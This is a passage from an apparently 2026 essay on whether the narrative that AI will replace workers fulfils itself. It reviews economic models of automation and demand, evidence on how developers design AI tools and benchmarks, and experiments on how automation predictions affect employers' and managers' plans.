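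Evidence on that fear only partly supports Shiller. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Worker survey* (2026), the share of workers concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% in a year. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. People who fear for their income usually have reason to save more, which economists call precautionary saving. But the Boston Fed found that more workers expected to save less. Its companion brief, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, adds that trouble affording things reinforced the effect of AI worries on saving plans. Workers who save less spend a larger share of their income, the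 opposite of the first step in Shiller's argument, though their total spending could still fall if their incomes did.

### Losing a job without being replaced

In Shiller's account, jobs are lost because demand falls, which can happen even if no AI system does anybody's job. Suppose frightened families put off buying cars. An insurer then sells fewer motor policies, receives fewer claims and needs fewer claims handlers. The prediction of fewer jobs would be correct, even though the prediction that AI would settle the claims was wrong. The government could respond by lowering interest rates or cutting taxes, without changing what any developer builds.

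Under the design claim, by contrast, handlers lose their jobs only if an automatic settler can do their work, and a tax cut would do little to bring those jobs back.

Shiller's argument therefore doesn't support the design claim. It would be relevant to automation only if weak spending also made firms more likely to replace their staff.

### A big push in reverse

Banerjee and Wang (2026) describe in *The Reverse Big Push* how weak spending could do this. Their title refers to an older theory that factories paying good wages create customers for one another, so building many at once is profitable when building one alone is not. Banerjee and Wang consider a city of service firms, such as law offices, design studios and accountants. All of the firms already use AI, and each either keeps a full team to work with it or lets it take over part of the team's work.

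A team improves the service, so the firm can charge more, and a smaller share of each sales dollar goes to AI fees. But the firm must pay salaries even when it has few clients. An automated firm has a smaller payroll and pays the AI supplier for each use. That supplier is outside the region, so its fees leave the local economy, whereas local workers and owners spend much of their income nearby.

The profits are

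*with a team: hM − wL*

*automated: aM − w(1 − d)L*

where *M* is the firm's sales, *w* the wage, *L* the size of the full team and *d* the share of the team that AI replaces. The letters *h* and *a* are the shares of each sales dollar that the firm keeps after paying for AI, with a team and without one. A firm with a team might charge $200 for a job and pay $20 in AI fees, which makes *h* 0.9. An automated firm might charge $150 and pay $45, which makes *a* 0.7. The two profits are equal when

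*M = dwL / (h − a)*

Suppose a full team costs 20, in any unit of money, and automation halves that. The firm is then indifferent between the full team and automation when sales are 10 / 0.2, or 50.

| Sales | Profit with a team | Profit when automated | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 − 20 = 34 | 42 − 10 = 32 | Keep the team |
| 50 | 45 − 20 = 25 | 35 − 10 = 25 | Either |
| 45 | 40.5 − 20 = 20.5 | 31.5 − 10 = 21.5 | Automate |

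The firms' choices can produce either the larger or the smaller market. Suppose clients outside the city always spend 24 at each firm, and residents own the firms and spend two-thirds of their income on local services. If every firm keeps its team and sells 60, 90% of that, or 54, stays in the city as wages and profits. Residents spend 36 of it locally, which together with the 24 from outside brings sales back to 60. If every firm automates and sells 45, 70% of that, or 31.5, stays in the city. Residents then spend 21 locally, and sales are again 45.

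Both situations last because a firm that switched alone would earn less. A firm that automated while the others kept their teams would earn 32 instead of 34, and one that rebuilt its team after all had automated would earn 20.5 instead of 21.5. Yet every firm earns more when all have teams. Local ownership doesn't remove the problem, because the AI fees leave the city whoever owns the firms. Falling wages can help by making teams cheaper to rebuild, but they also reduce what workers spend.

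In this example, expectations matter only in the narrow range where automated firms keep between about 67 and 73 cents of each dollar. Above that range, automation would pay even in the market of 60, and it would be the only lasting outcome. Below it, teams would pay even when every other firm had automated. Steadily improving AI would pass through this range, and a story could make a difference only during that time. Different numbers would make the range wider or narrower.

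### Why dates matter

Two outcomes can be possible without expectations having any influence. In the example, sales reach 50 when 40% of firms have teams. If firms looked only at current sales, they would all keep or rebuild their teams when the starting share was above 40%, and all automate when it was below, whatever anyone believed about the future.

Beliefs start to matter when firms look ahead and can reorganise only at certain times, which Banerjee and Wang assume are random for each firm. A firm that dismisses its team may not be able to rebuild it for years, so it has to guess how much clients will spend in the meantime. That spending depends on what other firms do when they get their own chances to reorganise.

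Suppose half the firms still have teams. Sales are about 51, so a team is slightly more profitable today. A firm that expects the others to automate as they get the chance will expect its own sales to average about 48 until its next chance, so it should automate. If it expects them to rebuild their teams, it will expect average sales of about 55 and should keep its own team. (These averages ignore interest and the cost of reorganising.) Whichever forecast the firms share comes true, even though the technology, wages and starting number of teams are the same in both cases. On the same assumptions, a shared expectation of automation could start the decline even when about three-quarters of firms still had teams.

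The managers in this model understand that their future sales depend on one another's choices, so by Biggs's definition they are closer to British drivers than to the bank's depositors. If they instead believed that AI would inevitably replace their teams, and later took the empty offices as proof, Biggs would call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Banerjee and Wang also describe conditions under which stories lose this power. High reorganising costs narrow the range in which both paths are possible. If firms can reorganise very often while random shocks move profits up and down, there is in theory a single outcome in almost every case. In the simplest version of the model, firms keep their teams if the tipping point is below half and automate if it is above half, so firms in the example would keep their teams. Better AI could determine the outcome by pushing the tipping point past half,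 which would start a wave of automation even though every firm would still earn more if they all kept their teams.

### What a scare could do

Banerjee and Wang's equations can connect Shiller's argument to automation, although their model does not include frightened consumers. If anxious residents spent 57% of their income on local services instead of 67%, sales would fall from 60 to about 49, even if every firm had a team. Firms that got the chance to reorganise would then start to automate.

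If such chances come every three years on average, and firms look only at current sales, the share with teams falls below 40% after about two years and nine months. From then on, the decline continues even if residents go back to their old spending habits, because too much money is leaving the city in AI fees. If the scare ended sooner, the decline would reverse. Fear of replacement could thus cause replacement without influencing any developer, but only if it changed spending a lot and for a long time. The Boston Fed's results show no sign of that yet.

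### The layoff trap

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In Banerjee and Wang's model, such a prediction could lead other firms to automate, because firms that believed it would expect weaker sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the same announcement, but in its model other firms would automate whether or not they believed Dorsey.

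They also start from the fact that workers are customers. Suppose ten firms share a market, and one of them replaces a worker who costs $100 a day with AI that costs $60. The firm saves $40 a day, but the displaced worker spends $50 a day less in that market. That loss falls equally on all ten firms, so the firm that automated loses only $5 in sales and comes out $35 a day ahead.

| A firm's daily gain or loss | The other nine keep the worker | The other nine automate |
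|---|---|---|
| It keeps the worker | $0 | −$45 |
| It automates | $35 | −$10 |

Automating leaves the firm $35 better off in either column, so it doesn't need to guess what the others will do. When all ten automate, each loses $10 a day. Even if the ten managers met, agreed that restraint would be better for everyone and expected one another to show it, each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that communication could not resolve the problem. In the full model, integrating AI gets harder with each further task, so firms may automate only some of the work, but their expectations about rivals still don't affect how much they automate.

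A general scare would not affect automation either. If consumers cut their spending by the same amount whatever firms did, every firm would earn less, but replacing a worker would still save $40 and cost the firm $5 in sales. Mistaken beliefs about the technology could affect automation. A manager who wrongly thought the AI cost $20 a day would automate too eagerly, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rule out such mistakes by assuming that every firm knows the costs and consequences.

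The two models also lead to different policies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, which is $45 a day in this example. The tax would have to last as long as displaced workers lacked replacement income. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams. These payments would fall to zero once every firm had a team again, because each firm would then have reason to keep its team. The government might also need to persuade firms that recovery was coming, which would achieve nothing in the layoff trap.

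### Which evidence would separate the models

Both papers present theoretical models without fitting them to a real economy. They differ mainly in how sales affect the choice to automate. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a team has a fixed cost and earns more as sales grow, so having one is worthwhile only when sales are high enough. In the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, people and AI produce the same output, and each replacement saves the same amount regardless of sales. Banerjee and Wang treat the layoff trap as the case in which local spending affects firms too weakly to outweigh the savings from automation.

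Researchers could therefore look for a change in local spending unrelated to AI, such as the opening of a large hospital in one of two similar cities. If firms there kept or rebuilt more of their teams than firms with the same AI tools and wages in the other city, that would favour Banerjee and Wang. Researchers could test the role of expectations more directly by telling a random half of a group of managers about other local firms' staffing plans, then comparing how many people each half hired over the following years. In the layoff trap, the information would not affect hiring.

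Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest checking whether profits shrink during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises them. They accept that AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale this test requires. The test also would not distinguish between the two models, because widespread automation lowers profits in both. A better test would compare industries with different numbers of competitors. In the layoff trap, firms with many rivals automate more because each bears less of the spending lost to its layoffs, while a monopolist bears all of it and has reason to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest customer support, where thousands of firms are adopting AI at once, as one place to start.

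Both problems shrink if displaced workers soon find work that pays as well, so data on their later earnings would show whether either model matters much in practice. Banerjee and Wang's model also depends on how much money leaves the area. An insurer that sells policies across the country gets very little of its sales from what its own claims handlers spend in their home town. When an American firm pays an American AI company, the money leaves the city but not necessarily the country, so the trap may threaten single regions, or countries that import their AI, more than the United States as a whole.

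## Do AI developers have a real choice between replacing and assisting workers?

In both models, firms choose among AI systems that others have already built. But the claim that narratives shape AI design is about developers. It holds only if developers have a real choice between replacing and assisting workers, and if the replacement narrative influences that choice.

### Which workers a tool assists

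In a 2026 reply to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. Expertise pays well only while it is scarce, as Acemoglu and colleagues themselves stress, so a tool that gives it to more people can also lower its value. Gans compares such tools to schools. When few people could read and write, those who could were well paid for it. Universal schooling took that advantage away, but nobody concludes from this that schooling is bad for workers.

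Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that they call the effect of such tools unclear, not harmful. Gans's point about prediction is harder to answer. One of Acemoglu and colleagues' example tools reads pupils' quiz answers and suggests how a teacher might group the class. They expect it to make teachers more effective, and think schools might even hire more of them. Gans answers that it might also let people with less training teach well, which would put experienced teachers under pressure. Nobody can tell which will happen until schools have used the tool for some time.

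Gans would rather start by identifying what the market fails to price, as it does with pollution from fossil fuels. One candidate is the rents that insurers can capture by automating, because the insurer ignores what its claims handlers lose. So there may still be a case for public policy even if the objection rules out a list of good and bad technologies.

Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb have pointed out that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. Ride-hailing apps, which Acemoglu and colleagues discuss, are an example. The apps took over the route-finding that taxi drivers had spent years learning, which opened the job to almost anyone with a car and a phone. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about 60%, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Similarly, software that settles insurance claims automatically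 might let a village agent settle claims that used to go to the handlers at head office.

Developers therefore can't choose to assist workers in general, only particular workers, and even then they may guess wrong about who gains. In *The Future Is Rosie?*, Riek and Irani (2025) go further. They say one myth they hear from fellow technologists is that augmenting workers instead of automating their tasks will prevent job losses.

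### What the buyer can undo

The buyer may also use a tool in a way its makers did not intend. Acemoglu and colleagues guessed that the cleaners' assistant and Amazon's Flex app differ more in intention than in technology. Another of their examples is the AI search tool that American patent examiners use to find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. Almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the patent office's AI search features by June 2024. The same software could make examiners' judgement more valuable if they spend the time they save on deeper comparisons, or do little more than save labour if the office expects each examiner to handle more applications.

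In the claims office, the only difference between the two products may be whether the system can pay a claim without approval. The adviser suggests a payment and the handler approves it. If the insurer removes the approval step, the adviser becomes an automatic settler. The insurer could even use records of which suggestions handlers accepted to identify the claims it could most safely stop checking. A developer who wants the product to remain an adviser would have to design it to prevent this change, for instance by having it show similar cases and never name an amount.

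Developers' design choices still matter. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) maps the purposes of systems that imitate people. Such systems can relieve people of drudgery, stand in for them or replace them, but they can also coach them, improve their work or collaborate with them. These uses can have different effects even with the same kind of model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people did creative work with a language model. Some used it as a ghostwriter, which produced the main content, and others as a sounding board, which commented on what they had written. The sounding board brought non-experts' work closer to the quality of experts' work. The ghostwriter made experts' work worse because they stayed too close to its draft.

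Kulveit and colleagues also cite research by Bansal and others showing that the most accurate model is not always the most helpful to the person working with it. People need to know when to overrule a model, and a more accurate one can be harder to predict. This research is the best evidence that developers have a choice at the design stage, because they may have to choose between a model that does better alone and one that helps a person do better.

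Building AI that assists workers can also be harder than building AI that replaces them. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) describes an experiment with radiologists. The AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, but giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They often overrode it when it was confident, and relied on it when it was unsure and their own assessment was better. A hospital that saw this result might prefer to let the tool work alone, whatever its managers believed about AI and jobs.

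### What inventors and start-ups aim at

Patents give some idea of what developers have chosen. Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, analysed 3,237 American AI patents. They first scored each one by how later inventors cited it:

*D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)*

Here *n₁* is the number of later patents that cite only this patent, *n₂* the number that cite both this patent and the older work it builds on, and *n₃* the number that cite only the older work. If these are 20, 5 and 5, the score is 15 / 30, or 0.5. The researchers called the top quarter of patents "disruptive", because later inventors treated them as a new starting point, and the bottom quarter "consolidating". They then compared the wording of the patents with official descriptions of job tasks and linked 933 tasks to one group or the other.

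Finally, they asked whether these tasks had anything in common. They gave each result a z-score, which measures how far it is from what random labels would produce. Scores above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. Tasks linked to consolidating patents tended strongly to be physical (6.7), predictable (6.6) and done alone (4.8). Those linked to disruptive patents tended to be mental (3.8). They were also more often done alone, but that result (1.8) could be due to chance.

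This study is better evidence that inventors have neglected teamwork than that automation dominates AI patents. Constantinides and Quercia, who both worked on it, cite it for the second claim, but the researchers labelled the tasks and not the purpose of each patent. A tool for a task that people do alone may still assist the person doing it. For example, a claims handler usually reads a repair estimate alone, and the adviser would help with that. The study's usable data also end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

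Constantinides and Quercia offer four reasons for the dominance of automation:

- Augmenting people is difficult.
- Research on how people use computers seldom reaches industry.
- Inventors share a worldview that prizes efficiency and control.
- Cutting labour costs pays quickly.

Of these explanations, only the worldview resembles a narrative, and Kim and colleagues do not test it against the others. One result favours the economists' explanation. Industries more exposed to disruptive AI patents tended to have more job vacancies in 2022, with a correlation of 0.73 when accommodation and food services were excluded. Inventors may have been working where labour was scarce, although the vacancy data come from a later year than the patents.

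More recent evidence comes from start-ups. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over 844 tasks, and 52 AI experts judged how well it could do them. The researchers then used a language model to match these tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor. In 41.0% of the matches, workers did not particularly want to hand over the task, which the researchers called a critical mismatch.

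That figure is less striking than it sounds. The average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted automated and tasks they didn't. Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, so if the researchers used the same cutoff to separate wanted from unwanted automation, start-ups choosing tasks at random would have landed on unwanted ones more than half the time. The start-ups seem to have paid little attention to what workers wanted. They concentrated on software development and business analysis.

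Workers' wishes don't divide neatly into automation and augmentation either. Their most common reason for wanting AI to take over a task was to free up time for more valuable work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Workers also tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, so the two groups may conflict as AI improves.

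### What developers intend

For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 202 workers and 197 developers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Both groups rated which traits an AI system should have for each of 171 work tasks. Workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers said they would make them polite, strict and imaginative. Both groups wanted systems that people could personalise and challenge. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate ratings for 10,131 tasks, but the main disagreements also appear in the human ratings alone.

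These traits describe a system's manner, not whether it replaces anyone. A system that settles claims automatically replaces the same number of handlers whether it is polite or blunt. The developers were also describing imaginary systems. None of them were managers, so they may have little say over what their employers sell. Still, the study suggests that developers misjudge what workers want, which could lead them to build unhelpful tools even if nobody intends to replace workers.

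Studies by observers who have spent time with engineers come closer to supporting the design claim. Riek and Irani describe research by the ethnographer Both, who spent three years with a self-driving car team in Berlin. Some of the roboticists treated driving as a list of separate problems, such as sensing, navigation and planning, which let them convince themselves and others that a complete system was nearly ready. Other researchers found that engineers who design robots for care work divide it in a similar way, giving the physical labour to the robot and the emotional labour to people. Nurses might not separate the two, since they may talk to a patient while washing them.

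Developers' beliefs about what work consists of seem to shape a design early. But the beliefs and the machine develop together, so it is hard to tell which shaped the other. Engineers may separate lifting from the rest of care work because they believe in automation, or because lifting is the part a robot can do.

### One model, two kinds of use

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) shows how people divide work with Anthropic's Claude models. Companies can build Claude into their own software through a programming interface. In records from that interface, 77% showed automation, mostly people handing over a whole task, and 12% showed augmentation. In the app, where individuals talk to Claude, the split was nearly even.

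The models therefore don't determine how people use them. But the comparison doesn't show that the interface caused the difference, because a company that has already decided to automate a task will choose the programming interface. An insurer could use that interface to build either a system that settles claims or one that advises the staff who handle them.

Kulveit and colleagues report that the augmentation share was 52% in a 2026 edition of the index, up from 47% in 2025. This suggests that better models have not yet pushed people out of the process, at least by Anthropic's classification. The change is small, and the figure predates the models released in autumn 2026.

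*The AI Skills Shift* (2026) also uses Anthropic's data but puts augmentation at 78.7%, and presents this as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer". It counts 3,364 task-level interaction patterns, which can give a very different result from counting conversations. Suppose an insurer's staff have AI record 900 claims on its own, and work with it ten times on each of nine other tasks. Automation then accounts for 91% of the 990 requests but only one of the ten tasks. Both figures are correct, so people can choose one to support or refute the replacement narrative, but neither measures how many people the insurer employs.

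### Scoring a model that works alone

A narrative could also influence developers through their goals, such as OpenAI's aim of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Researchers mostly measure progress toward such goals with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring method. Kulveit and colleagues observe that researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved when a system working alone does better than people. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, applies this standard to office work. Experts from 44 occupations compare a model's documents with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

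On such a test, a model gains nothing by teaching its user something or by asking a good question. Imagine two models that insurers could use on the same 100 claims:

| | Correct decisions working alone | Correct decisions with a handler |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 93 |
| Model B | 88 | 96 |

Model A ranks first when models are tested working alone, so its developer gets the publicity and other developers try to imitate it. An insurer that plans to keep its claims handlers would be better off with Model B, but it can't learn that from this ranking.

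In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a team of a person and a computer. They argue that such tests would steer developers toward AI that assists people, and would directly measure whether a system is helpful and whether people can understand it.

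Kulveit and colleagues suggest how to begin. Programmers would work on real software problems under four conditions:

- a person alone,
- AI alone,
- both working at the same time, and
- both working in turns.

The researchers would measure how many problems each group solved, how quickly they solved them, and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after, to see whether the programmers had learned anything. Kulveit and colleagues would also keep tests of AI working alone, since some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to be safe by themselves.

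Some researchers believe that benchmarks steer development toward replacement, but they do not measure this effect. They also acknowledge a simpler reason why most benchmarks leave people out: people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Researchers must recruit them, pay them and get ethical approval, and the results depend on each person's skill with AI. Simulated users would be cheaper, but they tend to lack real people's tiredness, emotions and biases. Researchers might therefore test models alone even if they all wanted to help workers.

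Training methods create a similar bias. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. AI companies had targeted both subjects, and computers can check the answers automatically. This suits them to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones. No person is needed to check whether a program runs, but checking whether advice helped a claims handler make a better decision requires a handler or a realistic simulation of one.

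The replacement narrative could influence AI design through benchmarks, but benchmarks would probably favour systems that work alone even without that narrative. If many developers began to compete on centaur evaluations, which test people and AI working together, researchers could see whether the developers' products changed. Such competition has barely begun, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI centaur benchmarks* page describes the lab's own evaluations as still in preparation.

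### Tasks that take people 27 hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, largely in software, with answers that researchers can check. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

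In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Everyday work may also be harder for them than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally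 with task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

METR's chart, like most benchmarks, shows what models can do alone. It has become part of the replacement narrative. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart widely on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

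Most claims are now short enough to automate, since a handler may need only half an hour for each. Whether to keep the handler therefore depends on how often the system makes mistakes and how much they cost. Suppose a handler working with Model B spends ten minutes on each of 100 claims, at $30 an hour. That costs $500 and leads to four fewer mistakes than Model A makes alone, so the handler is worth paying if an average mistake costs more than $125. Now suppose a later model gets 99 claims right alone and 99.5 with a handler. The $500 then prevents only half a mistake, so the handler is worth paying only if a mistake costs more than $1,000.

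Developers have a real choice between replacing and assisting claims staff when models are good enough to settle insurance claims but not nearly perfect. Weaker models could only advise staff, and if models become nearly perfect at a task, few insurers will pay for a system that only advises. How long the choice lasts depends on the task. It may already be ending for recording claims and calculating losses, where a computer can check much of the result. It is likely to last longer for negotiation, or for detecting fraud that may not come to light for years. It could also last if customers or the law insist on a human decision, however accurate the models are.

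Rapid progress also adds to the worry, which Acemoglu and colleagues mentioned, that AI will make a tool for workers obsolete before the tool pays off. If time horizons keep doubling at the present rate, they will grow 32-fold during an 18-month project. A team building the settler, however, can put each new model into its product. Developers who expect such progress might therefore reasonably avoid building advisers, even if they don't believe that AI's purpose is to replace people.

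Better models also make both products cheaper to build. A system that can do several days of programming work lets a small company build an AI adviser for an occupation too small to interest large software firms. Developers may therefore have more options but less time to profit from each.

### A trial that separates the story from the money

None of these studies varied what developers or investors believed and then measured what they built or funded. A trial could do this with developers by giving matched teams the same brief and varying only what they read beforehand. If the brief told half the teams to replace claims handlers, the trial would instead test whether developers follow instructions.

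Suppose researchers recruit 120 small teams of professional developers and give them all the same model and budget. An insurer asks every team to make claims cheaper to handle without causing more mistakes. Half the teams first read articles in which AI replaces office workers, and the other half read equally optimistic articles in which AI makes office workers better at their jobs. Within each group, half the teams compete for a prize based on how much their product saves in wages, and the other half for a prize based on how well claims handlers decide claims with its help.

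Judges who don't know what each team read would count how many of a handler's ten tasks each product takes over, and would test each product with and without a handler. If the reading changed the products under both prizes, that would support the design claim. If only the prize changed them, that would support the economists who think developers respond to what pays. If neither did, the model's abilities probably left the teams little choice.

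With 60 teams on each side, the margin of error for the share that build a settler would be about 18 percentage points, so the trial could detect only a large effect. Researchers could run a bigger trial with 1,000 investors, showing them the same two companies, varying the reading in the same way and letting them divide real money between the settler and the adviser. The margin of error for the share who put most of their money into the settler would be about 6 points.

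A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a few articles may have little effect on people who have heard for years about AI replacing workers. Researchers could partly address this by recruiting students who have not yet worked in the industry, or by following teams for a year instead of a week. Either study would still test individual teams, whereas van Lente's cycle works through tenders, staff and data that build up across a whole industry.

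## Do predictions of automation change what employers and workers do?

A narrative could also influence the people who buy AI systems and decide how many staff to keep. Researchers have tested this more directly than the effect on developers, by running information experiments on employers and workers. A few of these experiments also recorded what firms later did.

### Tax clerks and the 100% score

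The most direct test comes from Germany. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed every tax adviser in the country's official register, at more than 80,000 addresses. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they collected 1,736 usable responses, mostly from small practices, with a median of nine employees.

Each adviser estimated the share of core tasks that machines could already do in each of four occupations. Three-quarters of the advisers, chosen at random, then saw automatability scores from the research institute of Germany's employment agency next to their own estimates. The scores were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The remaining quarter saw only their own estimates. Almost everyone had guessed below the institute's scores, including 99.3% of respondents for tax clerks. Advisers who saw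 all four scores raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the occupation.

| Outcome | Uninformed practices | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Plan further training for staff | 76% | +5 points |
| Expected growth in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected growth in revenue | 12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Expected growth in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
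| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No clear effect |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No clear effect |
| Posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | No clear effect |

The advisers came to want more AI, but they did not want to employ fewer people. The government fixes many of their fees, so they expected to profit by serving more clients per hour. They planned to pass on very little of that gain to their employees as higher wages. They also became more likely to expect new kinds of work, such as writing instructions for AI systems.

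The vacancy figures matter most because respondents could not adjust them to please a researcher. Brüll and colleagues obtained them by matching the practices to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements. The informed practices' posting rate rose by an estimated 0.15 percentage points, with a range from −0.19 to +0.50, so the rate could have been anywhere from about 1.1% to 1.8%. This rules out a collapse in recruitment but not a modest fall, and four months is a short time to observe hiring in an office with nine employees.

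The highest possible automatability score is 100%, so the experiment is good evidence that employers don't cut jobs merely because they learn that machines could do the work. It also supports a weaker version of the claim that narratives matter, since a prediction made employers want to buy more AI. If enough employers reacted this way, developers would notice the demand. However, the experiment doesn't show whether these employers wanted tools that replace clerks or help them.

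German tax practices are also unlikely to lay people off. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and the law reserves some filings for licensed advisers. Some respondents said that clients want a person to talk to, and that some clients still bring in a box of receipts at the end of the year. An insurer with falling sales and plenty of applicants might have responded to the same score with layoffs.

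A score also leaves out much of what a narrative can include, such as a date by which the clerks will be gone or news that rivals have already dismissed theirs. Brüll and colleagues tested whether employers act on a higher estimate of feasibility, not whether they act on a frightening story about the future of work.

### A two-minute warning

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, came closer to testing such a story. In November 2025 they randomly assigned 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three roughly two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another evidence that it makes them more productive, and the third listed neutral facts about AI companies.

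The video about displacement lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with the neutral group, so about two in three managers who saw it scored below that group's average. They also planned for fewer staff, a smaller effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The video about productivity had no clear effect on average, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI.

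The warning made managers want less AI, which fits poorly with the view that the replacement narrative fulfils itself by making managers automate. In MacKenzie's terms, its effect on AI adoption was counterperformative, because predicting automation made managers less inclined to automate. Yet the warning also slightly lowered their staffing plans, as the narrative would predict. This combination resembles Shiller's account, in which fear reduces hiring even though no machine takes over anyone's work. The effect on staffing was largest among managers who reported little support for AI from their executives. But managers did not become less willing to argue for hiring or against layoffs, and the fall in staffing intentions came mainly from American managers.

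The managers answered within minutes of watching, and some may not have wanted to look callous by endorsing AI just after hearing about the people it displaces. We also can't attribute the difference between this result and the German one to the message alone. Three-quarters of the tax advisers were self-employed, so many of them would keep the profits from automation, whereas a middle manager might get none and lose half a team.

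Firms may also not act on their intentions. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed firms for longer. According to the experiment's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), some firms in a large German survey read in June 2024 about studies that had found substantial productivity gains from generative AI, while others learned how many firms in their own industry used AI. The resulting change in beliefs made firms more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. News about competitors also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices. A short message can therefore change what a firm does many months later, at least when a decision-maker reads it. However, none of the messages warned about jobs, so the experiment doesn't show how the replacement narrative affects staffing.

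### Sixty per cent, divided by two

A widely quoted survey seems to show a far larger effect. In December 2025 Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, publishing the results in *Harvard Business Review* the following month. Of the executives, 39% said their organisations had made small or moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% reported large cuts for the same reason, and another 29% were hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use.

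The numbers became less clear as outlets repeated them. HRTech Cube's *Study*, which reprints the press release for a longer March 2026 report, says that nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring, apparently by adding the three groups together. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) gives almost 60% for the same item. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the report's claim that cuts made in anticipation of AI are "thirty times" as common as cuts resulting from its actual use.

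The ratio of thirty comes from dividing 60% by 2%, but the 60% includes planned cuts and cuts of any size, while the 2% includes only large ones. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten. Both ratios are based on the number of organisations, so a company that let two people go counts as much as one that dismissed 2,000. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* mentions that Scaled Agile sponsors the institute. Scaled Agile sells training, and the report advises companies to train their staff and leaders.

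The greater weakness is that the survey relies on executives' explanations of their own decisions. An executive knows what the board discussed but not what it would have done without predictions about AI. Suppose an insurer's sales fall by 10%, its directors have read that AI will soon settle claims, and it dismisses 8% of its staff. Two executives at the same meeting could honestly give different reasons for the dismissals. Others may give the more flattering reason, which is the problem of AI-washing.

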